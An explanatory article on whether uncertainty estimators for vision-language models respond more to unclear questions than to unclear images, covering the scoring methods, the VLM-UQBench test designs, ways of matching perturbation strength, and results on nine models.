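# Modality bias in uncertainty estimates for vision-language models

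## How is a vision-language model's uncertainty measured?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and produces text. For example, someone can photograph a tin and ask what is in it. The answer may be wrong, and a guess often reads just like a well-founded answer. Researchers therefore build uncertainty estimators, which turn a model's output or internal state into a score, where a higher score means more reason to doubt the answer. An application can compare the score with a threshold to decide whether to show the answer, ask for a better photo or pass the question to a person.

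Images and text are two modalities, or kinds of input, and either can be a source of uncertainty. An uncertainty estimator has a modality bias if its score responds consistently more to uncertainty in one modality than to comparable uncertainty in the other. With such a bias, a score threshold that catches nearly every garbled question could still miss many unreadable photos. Whether current estimators are biased in this way is an open question, and the evidence is mixed.

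### From image and question to answer

Most VLMs are language models with an image encoder attached. The encoder divides the picture into a grid of square patches and converts each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels with patches 14 pixels wide yields 576 patches. Another layer converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The language model then processes the patches and question tokens together as one sequence, so what it computes for the word "label" can depend on the patches where the label appears.

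A vision-language model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the sequence so far. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, stopping when it picks a token that marks the end. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), repeated runs give essentially the same answer. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling), the answers can differ between runs, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens.

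In visual question answering, a model answers an everyday-language question about an image. The task is useful for studying uncertainty because many of the answers are short enough to mark right or wrong. VizWiz, an often-used dataset, contains photos taken by blind people, the questions they asked about them, and ten crowdsourced answers to each question. Many of the photos are blurred, dark or badly framed.

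### Where the doubt comes from

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that draws its human-labelled examples from VizWiz, sorts uncertain inputs by the source of the uncertainty. The source can be the image, as when someone asks "what is the dose?" about a medicine bottle whose label is too blurred to read. It can also be the question, as when a sharp photo of the bottle comes with the words "what the of is Tuesday this?".

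Uncertainty can also come from how the question and the image fit together. If a photo shows a red cup beside a blue one, the question "What colour is the cup?" has no single answer, even if the photo and the question are each clear on their own. Wang and colleagues call this cross-modal uncertainty, and they include in it questions whose answer is not in the picture.

The source of uncertainty matters mainly because each source has a different remedy (retaking the photo, rewording the question, or pointing at a cup). The distinctions between sources are partly a matter of convention, though. Asking about "the cup on the left" resolves the two-cup problem, so it could equally be classed as an unclear question.

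Researchers also classify uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a question has two defensible answers, and a better model would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data or a better model could reduce it.

### Scores from token probabilities

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, divide estimators by the access they need. A white-box estimator needs something from inside the model, such as token probabilities, attention or hidden states. A black-box estimator needs only the answers. The difference has practical weight, because companies that sell access to a model over the internet often return the text and nothing else. Wang and colleagues tested nine general-purpose scores, all from work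 on text-only language models, and on Google's closed Gemini models they could compute just four. (Other estimators rely on a confidence that the model states in words or numbers, or come from researchers who designed them for images and text together.)

Take a greedy answer of T tokens, and let pₜ be the probability that the model gave to the t-th token, given the image, the question and the answer so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. The score that researchers call maximum sequence probability, or MSP, is the negative logarithm of that product:

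MSP = −Σ log pₜ

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer's probability is their product, 0.36, and its uncertainty score is the negative natural logarithm of that product, 1.02. Length distorts this score because each extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, so long answers can get high uncertainty scores even when each token was fairly probable. For example, an answer of ten tokens with probability 0.9 each scores 1.05, while a one-token answer with probability 0.5 scores only 0.69.

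Perplexity corrects for length by taking the average:

Perplexity score = −(1/T) Σ log pₜ

With this average, the ten-token answer scores 0.11 and the coin toss still scores 0.69, so the order flips. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, so it gives the same ranking. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, used the same average with the sign reversed to predict translation quality without a reference translation. However, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that averaging amounts to assuming that uncertainty does not depend on the length of the answer, which is only sometimes approximately true.

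MSP and perplexity both ignore the tokens that the model did not choose. Mean token entropy, which Fomicheva and colleagues also used, takes in the whole distribution at each step:

Mean token entropy = (1/T) Σ Hₜ, where Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.5. If one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy of that step is 0.69. If fifty other tokens share the remaining 0.5 equally, the entropy is 2.65. MSP and perplexity are the same in both cases.

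Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the answer's probability with and without the input. Let qₜ be the probability of the same token given only the earlier words of the answer, with no image and no question:

PMI score = −(1/T) Σ (log pₜ − log qₜ)

If the model gives "white" a probability of 0.6 with the input and 0.05 without it, the score is −2.48, and the input contributed a lot. If both probabilities are 0.6, the score is 0, because the model was just as likely to write "white" without the input. The formula removes the image and question together, so it cannot separate their contributions. The software library behind most of Wang and colleagues' PMI results also departs from the definition above, because it takes qₜ from the same pass over the image and question, at the last positions of the prompt.

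The last white-box score, P(True), comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model first answers the question. A second prompt then repeats the question, presents that answer as a proposal and offers two options, true and false. The score depends on the probability that the model gives to the first option:

P(True) score = −log p("True")

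A probability of 0.8 gives 0.22, and a probability of 0.3 gives 1.20. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Showing the model several of its own alternative answers before the true-or-false question helped, especially on short-answer tasks.

### Scores from repeated answers

The remaining four scores are based on how much a model's answers differ when it is given the same image and question several times. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7. More samples usually give better scores, but Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) got useful scores from three in *Generating with Confidence*. At a temperature of zero the answers do not vary, so these methods cannot measure uncertainty.

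Repeated sampling measures the spread of possible answers to an input, while MSP and perplexity score the one answer the model gave. Lin and colleagues call the spread "uncertainty" and reserve "confidence" for scores of a particular answer. In their tests on text questions, scores specific to each answer identified correct answers better than measures of the spread did.

Lexical similarity estimates uncertainty from how much wording the sampled answers share. The score is the average overlap across all pairs of answers, negated so that less overlap means more uncertainty. Wang and colleagues measure overlap with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that both answers contain in the same order. The method takes little compute and needs no second model, but it counts answers with the same meaning and different wording, such as "tomato soup" and "a tin of soup, tomato flavour", as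 a partial disagreement.

The other three use an entailment classifier to get from wording to meaning. This is a smaller language model (DeBERTa, in most of this work) trained to label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It receives only text, not the photo.

The degree matrix score, DegMat, is due to Lin and colleagues. Put the M sampled answers along both sides of a table and fill each cell with the probability that one answer entails the other. The sum of an answer's row is its degree, a measure of how much company it has. With these degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, and I as the identity matrix,

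DegMat = trace(M·I − D) / M²

This is the average distance between answers over all cells of the table. It is 0 when every answer entails every other.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, had long answers in mind, of a hundred words or more, where two texts can resemble each other overall and still disagree on the facts. Their method splits each answer into sentences and checks whether the other answers support each one. From the classifier's raw outputs for entailment (e) and contradiction (c), it computes a similarity and then averages:

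similarity = exp(e) / (exp(e) + exp(c))

LUQ = 1 − the mean similarity of each answer to the others, averaged over all answers

The version that Wang and colleagues ran does not split answers into sentences. It therefore closely resembles DegMat on the short replies typical of visual question answering, except that it omits the classifier's "neither" category.

Semantic entropy, from Kuhn and colleagues, first sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and then measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. With p(c) as the probability of group c,

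Semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Their example is a question about the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy over the three wordings is 0.94. Merging the two that mean Paris lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer, since most of the original uncertainty was about phrasing. The grouping works reasonably well on text questions. When the researchers labelled 300 generated answers by hand, the classifier's judgments were right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Wang and colleagues have no human check of this kind for the answers in their benchmark.

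When token probabilities are available, p(c) is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in a group. When they are not, p(c) is the group's share of the sampled answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call this second variant discrete semantic entropy and found that it performs about as well as the first. Semantic entropy can therefore be either a white-box or a black-box method. Vashurin and colleagues list the two variants in separate classes. Wang and colleagues class the score as black-box, yet use summed probabilities for open models and answer counts for Gemini. Some of any gap between open and closed models on this score may therefore come from the different ways of calculating p(c).

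### A worked example

Go back to the tin. The photo is decent, the question is "what is in this?", and of ten sampled answers seven mean tomato soup, two mean beans and one means peaches. By counting,

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

(a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). If the answers had split four, three and three, the entropy would be about 1.09, just below the maximum of 1.10 for three meanings. DegMat would rise from 0.46 to 0.66 and LUQ from 0.51 to 0.73, assuming an idealised classifier that outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. All three scores rise with the wider spread, though their scales differ.

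The split could have gone from 7/2/1 to 4/3/3 for several reasons. The photo may have been blurred, the question may have been garbled, other tins may have been in the frame, or the model may never have learned this brand of soup. The entropy is 1.09 in every case because it is calculated only from the three counts. White-box scores have the same limitation, because each pₜ already depends on both the image and the question. Wang and colleagues criticize existing estimators in general for compressing everything into a single number. A user who sees 1.09 has a reason to distrust the answer but can't tell whether to retake the photo or rephrase the question.

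A low score does not guarantee that the answer is correct. If a model misreads the label the same way in all ten samples, the entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method targets arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and does not catch errors that the model makes consistently.

### Judging an estimator with AUROC

Researchers mostly grade uncertainty estimators by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unclear input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one.

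Suppose three blurred photos have entropies of 1.1, 0.8 and 0.4, and three sharp ones have 0.9, 0.3 and 0. The AUROC is the fraction of the nine blurred-sharp pairs in which the blurred photo has the higher entropy, with a tie counting as half. The first blurred photo has higher entropy than all three sharp ones, and the other two each have higher entropy than two of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect estimator scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the estimator tends to assign higher uncertainty to the clear inputs.

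AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or taking its exponential does not change it. Vashurin and colleagues write the sequence score as one minus the probability, while Wang and colleagues use a negative logarithm, but both forms give the same AUROC. Because only the order matters, a high AUROC does not mean that a score can be read as a probability of error. As Kadavath and colleagues put it, AUROC is "indifferent to calibration".

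The same statistic is used in two tests, one comparing unclear inputs with clear ones, as above, and the other comparing wrong answers with right ones. Farquhar and colleagues ran the second test on text questions, where semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. An estimator can do well on one test and badly on the other, because a model sometimes answers correctly from a poor photo or incorrectly from a good one.

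Wang and colleagues have 150 clean items and between 122 and 150 for each kind of unclear input. Their 95% intervals extend 0.04 to 0.07 on either side of each AUROC, which is too wide to rank estimators with similar scores. Each of their comparisons is between one kind of unclear input and the clean items, so an AUROC of 0.80 for blurred photos means that the uncertainty score tends to be higher for blurred photos than for clean ones. They did not test whether any score can separate a blurred photo from a garbled question.

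## What would show that an estimator favours one input?

The claim that vision-language models favour text can mean three things. It can mean that the model's answers rely more on the text than on the image. For example, given a photo of a blue sky and a passage that calls the sky grey, the model answers "grey". It can mean that an uncertainty estimator detects unclear questions better than unclear images, as measured by AUROC. Or it can mean that the estimator's score rises more for a damaged question than for a damaged image when both do equal harm.

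An estimator shows modality bias in the strict sense only if its uncertainty estimate rises by different amounts when the image and the text are equally damaged, because the definition requires the uncertainty in the two inputs to be comparable. This is also the hardest claim to test, since researchers have not agreed on how to judge when a blurred photo and a misspelt question are equally bad.

### Answers that lean on text

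Researchers usually study modality bias by giving a model an image and a text that contradict each other. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) paired pictures with mismatched captions and asked models to report what one or the other showed. The models varied, relying more on the caption in some settings and more on the image in others.

Which input a model follows also depends on how clear each input is. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) measured how uncertain six models were about the text and the image separately. The more uncertain a model was about the text relative to the image, the less often it followed the text. The paper calls the relative uncertainty at which a model follows either input equally often its balance point. This measures preference better than a raw count of answers because it accounts for how uncertain each input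 leaves the model.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, damaged both inputs on purpose. They took 2,765 questions, each with an image and a passage that supported different answers, blurred the image at up to five strengths and replaced up to 100% of the words in the passage. Across all 36 combinations, the preferences of four open models shifted towards whichever input was less damaged. A short formula predicted most of this:

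preference for the text's answer = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π₀

Here e_T is the evidence from the passage, measured as the change in the model's log-odds between the two answers when it is given only the passage. The evidence from the image, e_V, is measured the same way, and π₀ is the model's preference when it is given neither. The weights β_T and β_V measure how much the model uses each kind of evidence when it is given both.

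Suppose the passage contributes +4 and the image −2, with weights of 0.6 for text and 1 for the image, and no prior preference. The weighted sum is 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, which gives the text's answer a probability of 0.60. The model follows the text even though it gives the image more weight, because the passage is stronger evidence. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one damaged input and predicted unseen combinations with an R² of 0.80 to 0.86 for three of the models and 0.69 for the fourth.

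None of this involves an uncertainty estimator. A model could follow a wrong caption and still give ten widely varying answers, and the uncertainty score would rise as it should. It could also ignore a blurred photo, guess from the wording of the question and repeat the guess ten times, which would give a score near zero. So a model's reliance on text might bias an estimator, but it doesn't show that the estimator is biased.

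### Better detection of one source

A gap in AUROC is more relevant evidence, but it has two possible explanations. The estimator may respond less to problems in images than in text, or the unclear images may be easier for the model to handle.

A test set might contain 100 blurred photos, 40 of which the model can still read perfectly, and 100 garbled questions, none of which makes sense. An estimator that favours neither input would score the 40 readable photos like clean ones and everything else higher. Its AUROC would be 1.00 for the questions but 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 for the photos, because a readable blurred photo scores higher than a clean one only half the time. The gap of 0.20 comes entirely from the choice of photos.

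Equal AUROCs against clean inputs don't rule out bias either. Suppose an estimator scores clean inputs 1, blurred photos 2 and equally harmful garbled questions 5. Both AUROCs are perfect, but a threshold of 3 flags every garbled question and no blurred photos.

Telling the two sources apart is a further task, which Wang and colleagues did not test. The estimator in the last example can separate photos from questions because it is biased. An unbiased estimator gives equally harmful inputs the same score, so it needs a second output to show which input is responsible. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal features to separate errors where the visual evidence failed from errors where the model did not know the entity. A linear classifier on visual features averaged a PR-AUC of 97.3 across four models, where 100 is perfect detection. Seeing versus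 knowing is a different split from image versus question, but the result suggests that a model's internal state can hold information about the causes of its errors that its answers do not reveal.

### Comparing unclear items with clean ones

Wang and colleagues used two test designs. One compares inputs that people labelled as unclear with inputs that they labelled as clean.

Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) introduced the labels in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* They showed crowd workers a photo, a question and ten answers, and asked them to tick every reason why the answers differed from one another, using a list of nine. Six reasons concern the photo and question: low-quality image, answer not present in the image, invalid question, difficult question, ambiguous question and subjective question. The other three concern the answers: synonyms, different levels of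 detail and spam. Five workers labelled each item, so each reason has between zero and five votes per item.

Wang and colleagues turned the votes for VizWiz items into four subsets with 572 unique items in total.

| Subset | Items | Votes required, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 150 | At most one for low-quality image; at most two for each of answer not present, invalid, difficult, ambiguous, subjective and synonyms |
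| Image | 150 | At least four for low-quality image; at most two for each of the same other reasons |
| Text | 150 | At least three for invalid or subjective; at most one for low-quality image; fewer than five for ambiguous and for answer not present |
| Cross-modal | 122 | All five for ambiguous or answer not present |

Three researchers then went through the selected items by hand and removed labelling errors and unclear cases.

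The design's main advantage is that the photos and questions are real, but its rules do not make the subsets equally unclear. An image item needs four votes, a text item three and a cross-modal item five, and a vote records only that a worker noticed a problem, not how bad it was.

The text subset is also less pure than the image subset, because its rule allows up to four votes for "answer not present" while the image rule allows two. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that invalid questions often co-occur with "answer not present". On a scale where 100 means that one reason always occurs with the other, invalid questions scored 89 and low-quality images scored 44. Many text items therefore probably have a second problem, which could make them easier to detect for reasons unrelated to any bias.

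The clean items aren't perfectly clean either. Bhattacharya and colleagues labelled only items on which at least two of the ten answers differed, so every clean item drew some disagreement. When Wang and colleagues applied their rule for clean items to a separate pool of VizWiz questions, 21.4% of the crowd's answers were "unanswerable". Every comparison uses the same clean items, so this should make every source harder to detect, but it wouldn't obviously favour one of them.

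Most cross-modal items (102 of 122) also have a majority of votes for synonyms, so a score could reflect variety in wording. Wang and colleagues checked this with items whose crowd answers differed only in wording or level of detail. After matching these with clean items on answerability and other reasons for disagreement, they found AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.51, about chance level.

### Comparing an item with its own damaged copy

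The other design starts with a clean item, damages the image or the question, and compares the scores before and after. The subject of the photo, the topic and the model's knowledge stay the same, so they can't explain a difference. Researchers also need no human labels and can produce as many pairs as they like.

Wang and colleagues used 900 images: 150 from the clean VizWiz subset, 150 from VQAv2 (a dataset of questions about everyday photos) and 600 from CLEVR. CLEVR consists of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with a complete record of each object's colour, size, material, shape and position, so a program can work out the right answer. They applied fifteen families of perturbation, with these strengths on VizWiz:

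| Input | Family | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Blur | Gaussian blur with a radius of 5, 10 or 15 pixels |
| Image | Gaussian noise | Random values added to each pixel, with a standard deviation of 100, 200 or 250 on a scale of 0 to 255 |
| Image | Brightness | Brightness multiplied by 0.2 or 4 |
| Image | Pixelate | Blocks of 10 or 15 pixels |
| Image | Cutout | 20% or 40% of pixels turned black |
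| Image | Salt-and-pepper | 30% or 60% of pixels turned black or white |
| Image | Solarize | Pixel values above a threshold of 1 or 2 inverted |
| Text | Typos | 5% or 16% of letters replaced |
| Text | Drop words | 17% or 25% of words removed |
| Text | Shuffle words | Phrases swapped |
| Text | Invalid rewrite | A natural-sounding question that no longer makes sense for the picture |
| Text | Subjective rewrite | A question that asks for an opinion |
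| Cross-modal | Ambiguous rewrite | A detail removed, so that the question fits several objects |
| Cross-modal | Evidence removed (question) | A question about something hidden or out of frame |
| Cross-modal | Evidence removed (image) | The regions most relevant to the question darkened |

Some of these edits can change the correct answer as well as add uncertainty. One example of the subjective rewrite turns "What color is the flower?" into "Don't you think the color of flower looks beautiful?", which is a different question with a different answer. A model may be right to vary its replies more on the second question. Wang and colleagues accept that both text rewrites and dropped words can change the correct answer, and they do not count wrong answers after these edits as hallucinations. Solarization has a similar problem on questions about colour, because at these thresholds it inverts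 almost the whole picture.

### Counting how often the score rises

The Uncertainty Reflection Rate, or URR, is the share of items whose score is higher after the perturbation than before. Here are ten invented items, with a score before and after blurring the photo:

| Item | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.42 | rise |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.51 | rise |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | tie |
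| 4 | 0.22 | 0.30 | rise |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.41 | fall |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.66 | rise |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.57 | fall |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.18 | rise |
| 9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | fall |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.54 | rise |

Six of the ten scores rise and the tie counts as no rise, so the URR is 0.60. A second version counts a tie as half a rise, which gives 0.65. Item 6 rises by 0.51 and item 4 by 0.08, but both count equally. An estimator could therefore have a URR of 0.80 for both blurred photos and misspelt questions, even if its scores rise far more for the questions.

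It is tempting to read any URR above 0.5 as a response to the damage and any URR below it as a failure to respond. Ties make this wrong. If a researcher runs the same unchanged input twice, the ten sampled answers differ by chance, and the score is as likely to rise as to fall. But some scores will tie, most easily when the model is sure and gives the same answer every time. If a share t of the items tie, the expected URR without any perturbation is

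(1 − t) / 2

With 8% ties, that is 0.46.

Wang and colleagues measured this sampling-noise level directly. They split the ten answers to each clean input into the first five and the last five, scored each half using lexical similarity, DegMat and LUQ, and counted how often the second half scored higher. Pooled over all 900 images, the level was between 0.45 and 0.48 for the four models they tested this way. When they counted ties as half, it was between 0.49 and 0.51, as expected if ties cause the shortfall from 0.5.

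The pooled figure doesn't show that the level ranged from 0.35 to 0.52 across the individual sets of 150 images. On a set with a level of 0.35, a URR of 0.48 is a substantial rise, but someone comparing it with 0.5 would conclude that the score had fallen. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each URR with the level for the same model and dataset, and count it as a response only if its 95% interval is above that level.

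Each half has only five answers, whereas the scores for perturbed inputs use ten. When the researchers repeated the comparison with two fresh draws of ten answers, the number of image and text edits that counted as a response changed little.

A harder objection is that the score may rise after any edit, harmful or not. To test this, Wang and colleagues made five small changes that should not change the answer: JPEG compression, a thin crop around the border, a 10% change in brightness, a change in punctuation or capital letters, and a paraphrase. With ties counted as half, the URR stayed within 0.02 of the noise level on all four models. The benchmark's harmful perturbations of the same items raised it 0.11 to 0.20 above that level. However, on Gemma 4 12B the harmless question edits reached 0.56 while the harmless image edits stayed at 0.50, so even small changes of wording moved that model's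 scores a little. The harmless edits were also much milder than the harmful ones, so the test does not show what a large but harmless change would do.

### When are a blur and a typo equally bad?

The noise level shows whether a score responds to an edit. To show bias, a researcher also has to compare an image edit with a question edit, but a blur radius in pixels and a percentage of misspelt letters have no common scale. If blur raises the score on 70% of items and typos raise it on 55%, the estimator may be biased towards images, or the blur may have been the more severe edit.

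On CLEVR, the benchmark's image edits cause more errors than its question edits. In a separate run on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Wang and colleagues found that image edits turned a correct answer wrong in 41.6% of eligible pairs, compared with 18.1% for question edits. Even an unbiased estimator should therefore respond more to the image edits. In Wang and colleagues' tests, scores did rise above the noise level more often for image edits than for question edits, but the greater harm done by the image edits could explain at least part of that.

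The most obvious remedy is to choose perturbation strengths that reduce the model's accuracy by the same amount. This assumes that the score should track wrong answers, which is reasonable for someone who wants to catch them whatever their cause. But the match holds only for one model on one task. On questions about whether an object exists, a blur radius of 10 turned 34.9% of all Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers from correct to wrong, and the stronger typo setting turned 31.8%. On questions about an object's attributes, the figures for the same model and settings were 26.0% and 7.1%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the existence questions, they were 38.0% and 3.1%.

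Two edits can also reduce accuracy equally while harming different numbers of items. Suppose blur makes 30 of 100 photos unreadable and leaves the other 70 as readable as before, while typos make all 100 questions somewhat harder. Each edit reduces the number of correct answers by 30. An ideal score rises on all 100 misspelt questions, for a URR of 1.00. On the photos it rises on the 30 unreadable ones and, by chance, on about half of the rest, for a URR of 0.65. The URRs are far apart even though the score is unbiased and the accuracy loss is the same. Researchers who match on accuracy therefore need to check which items the edits harmed as well as how many. They also have to decide how to treat refusals, because "I can't tell" is neither a correct answer nor a confident mistake.

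Another option is to match on human disagreement, by blurring photos and garbling questions until people give equally varied answers. This has the advantage of not depending on any model, but it assumes that people and models find the same things hard. People easily read through many typos, while a typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens for a model. A model that shrinks photos before processing them may lose small print that a person can still read. The VizWiz subsets come closest to this approach, but, as the vote rules show, they record why people disagreed without equalising how much they disagreed.

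A more mechanical solution is to choose image and text edits that move their inputs equally far in embedding space. An embedding model converts an input into a vector, and the distance between the vectors of the original and the edited input measures the size of the edit. One could compare edits this way with a model that puts images and text in the same space. This assumes that a given distance means the same thing for a picture as for a sentence, and that the embedding captures whatever matters for the answer. But changing "left" to "right" in a question may barely move its vector while reversing the correct answer.

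Simpler distances, such as the root-mean-square difference between pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1, have the same weakness. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 and hardly affects what anyone can read. Blacking out a white patch that covers 1% of the picture also gives 0.1, but if the patch is the label showing the dose, the question becomes unanswerable.

Two other approaches avoid arbitrary units. Barua and colleagues use log-odds to put a blurred image and a noisy passage on one scale, which measures how strongly each still supports its answer. But this requires text that contains evidence, and a question such as "what is the dose?" supports no answer by itself. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) replaced images with written descriptions, so that the model received roughly the same content as a picture or as text. Models were much more confident about the text before visual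 fine-tuning, but only slightly more confident afterwards. This comparison assumes that the description neither drops details nor makes the content easier, but writing a description usually involves some of the visual interpretation that the model would otherwise have to do.

*When Modalities Conflict* matches inputs on the model's own uncertainty about each one. This works for studying which input a model follows, but it would be circular for testing an estimator. The researcher would use an uncertainty score to decide that the inputs were equally uncertain, so any bias in that score would also bias the match.

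Of these methods, matching edits by equal loss of accuracy seems the most useful because it measures the harm that users care about, provided that researchers match separately for each model and task and use only edits that preserve the correct answer. A result from a single pair of strengths might not hold at others, so a convincing result would show the same imbalance over a range of matched strengths.

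Wang and colleagues used none of these methods and instead judged by eye how strongly to alter the images. The first version of their paper describes a tool that showed experts batches of original and altered images and let them adjust the damage with a slider. They looked for visible damage that could plausibly cause disagreement but left the main object recognisable. For the text, they instead adjusted the instructions to the language model that rewrote the questions.

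How badly damaged an image looks is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses on it. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested nine models on damaged images and compared the visual severity of each kind of damage with the loss of accuracy. The correlations were weak to moderate, and for glass blur, the mildest level reduced accuracy the most and the strongest reduced it the least.

Two edits are much easier to match when they change the same input, because an image edit has no natural counterpart among question edits. Wang and colleagues took 131 CLEVR questions and edited each in two ways. In a scene with a metal cube and a metal sphere, the ambiguous edit changed "What shape is the yellow metal object?" to "What shape is the metal object?", which has two answers. The control edit kept the answer unique, and in 85 of the pairs it removed the same number of descriptive words as the ambiguous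 edit. The ambiguous version raised the URR by 0.22 to 0.28 more than the control on three models, so the size of the edit can't be the main reason for the rise. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, the difference shrank to 0.085, with an interval that includes zero, on the 50 pairs where no answer was cut short.

### Searching for the smallest change that breaks a model

One can also fix the effect and measure how large an edit is needed to produce it. In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) search for small changes to the image, the text or both that make a model fail, and compare how large the changes must be in each case.

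Their task is to draw boxes around named objects. They score the model by the overlap between its boxes and the correct ones, from 0 to 1, and start only from inputs where it scores at least 0.5. A search program mixes twelve kinds of image damage, such as blur, fog and cutouts, with eight kinds of prompt damage, such as split words, sound-alike spellings ("ella font" for "elephant") and irrelevant text around the instruction. It keeps a population of 50 mixtures and recombines and alters the better ones for up to 100 generations. It simultaneously minimises the overlap, the root-mean-square change in the pixels, and the distance between text embeddings of the old and new prompts. The search stops early if the overlap is at most 0.25, the pixel change at most 0.1 and the text distance at most 0.3.

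The four models they analysed had different weaknesses. On photos with a single object, image changes alone made Qwen3-VL-4B fail in 5.3% of cases and prompt changes alone in 93.7%, counting both badly placed and missing boxes as failures. For InternVL3.5-8B the figures were 78.1% and 87.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The two models use language models from the same family, so the language model alone is less likely to explain Qwen's weakness to prompt changes. Changing both inputs at once made models fail about as often as changing only the prompt, but it needed significantly smaller text edits in 12 of 16 combinations of model and scene type.

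The failure rate also depends heavily on how failure is defined. When the researchers changed both inputs on driving scenes, Kimi-VL failed in 10% of cases if only wrong or missing boxes counted, and in all cases if output in the wrong format counted too.

This method does not solve the matching problem. Weissl and colleagues chose the limits of 0.1 for images and 0.3 for text, and they say themselves that the two budgets "are not metrically equivalent". Their summary score averages a measure of visual change with the share of characters edited, so it treats a given amount of one as equal to a given amount of the other. In a study with human participants, people rejected 21.6% of Qwen's test cases because the prompt was unclear and 11.5% because the image was. The search may therefore have damaged the prompts more severely than the images, which is some reason for caution about Qwen in particular.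 Agreement between participants was low, though, so human judgment would also be unreliable as a common scale.

More importantly for modality bias, Weissl and colleagues tested answers, not uncertainty scores. If a garbled prompt makes a model fail and its uncertainty score rises sharply, the score is working, however fragile the model is. But the user gets no warning if the score stays low when a slightly blurred photo makes the model fail. Researchers could use the same search to help find out which of these happens, by recording the score at the smallest image change and the smallest prompt change that each produce a wrong answer. The two changes would then be equally harmful for the same item, at least in the sense that each made the model answer it wrongly.

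## Do estimators detect unclear questions better than unclear images?

Estimators detect unclear questions slightly better than unclear images on the human-labelled VizWiz items. Wang and colleagues tested nine vision-language models, and on every one, semantic entropy separated unclear questions from clean items at least as well as it separated unclear images. The AUROC averages about 0.84 for unclear questions, 0.79 for unclear images and 0.75 for cross-modal items. The difference between questions and images shrinks or reverses with some scores and prompts.

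### Semantic entropy on nine models

The first six models in the table are open, and the three Gemini models are closed. The last column repeats the comparison using the average AUROC of the four sampling-based scores (semantic entropy, lexical similarity, DegMat and LUQ).

| Model | Image | Text | Cross-modal | Text lead | Text lead, four-score mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
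| Gemma 4 12B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.77 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.73 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.67 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 | +0.12 | +0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
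| Average | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | +0.05 | +0.04 |

Most of the individual leads are inconclusive. Each AUROC has a 95% interval that extends 0.04 to 0.07 on either side. If two independent AUROCs each have a margin of 0.05, the difference between them has a margin of 0.07, and only one of the leads for semantic entropy is larger than that. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller, because the image and text comparisons use the same clean items and so share some error. For semantic entropy, only Gemini 3.1 Pro has intervals that don't overlap, with 0.60 to 0.73 for images and 0.74 to 0.84 for text.

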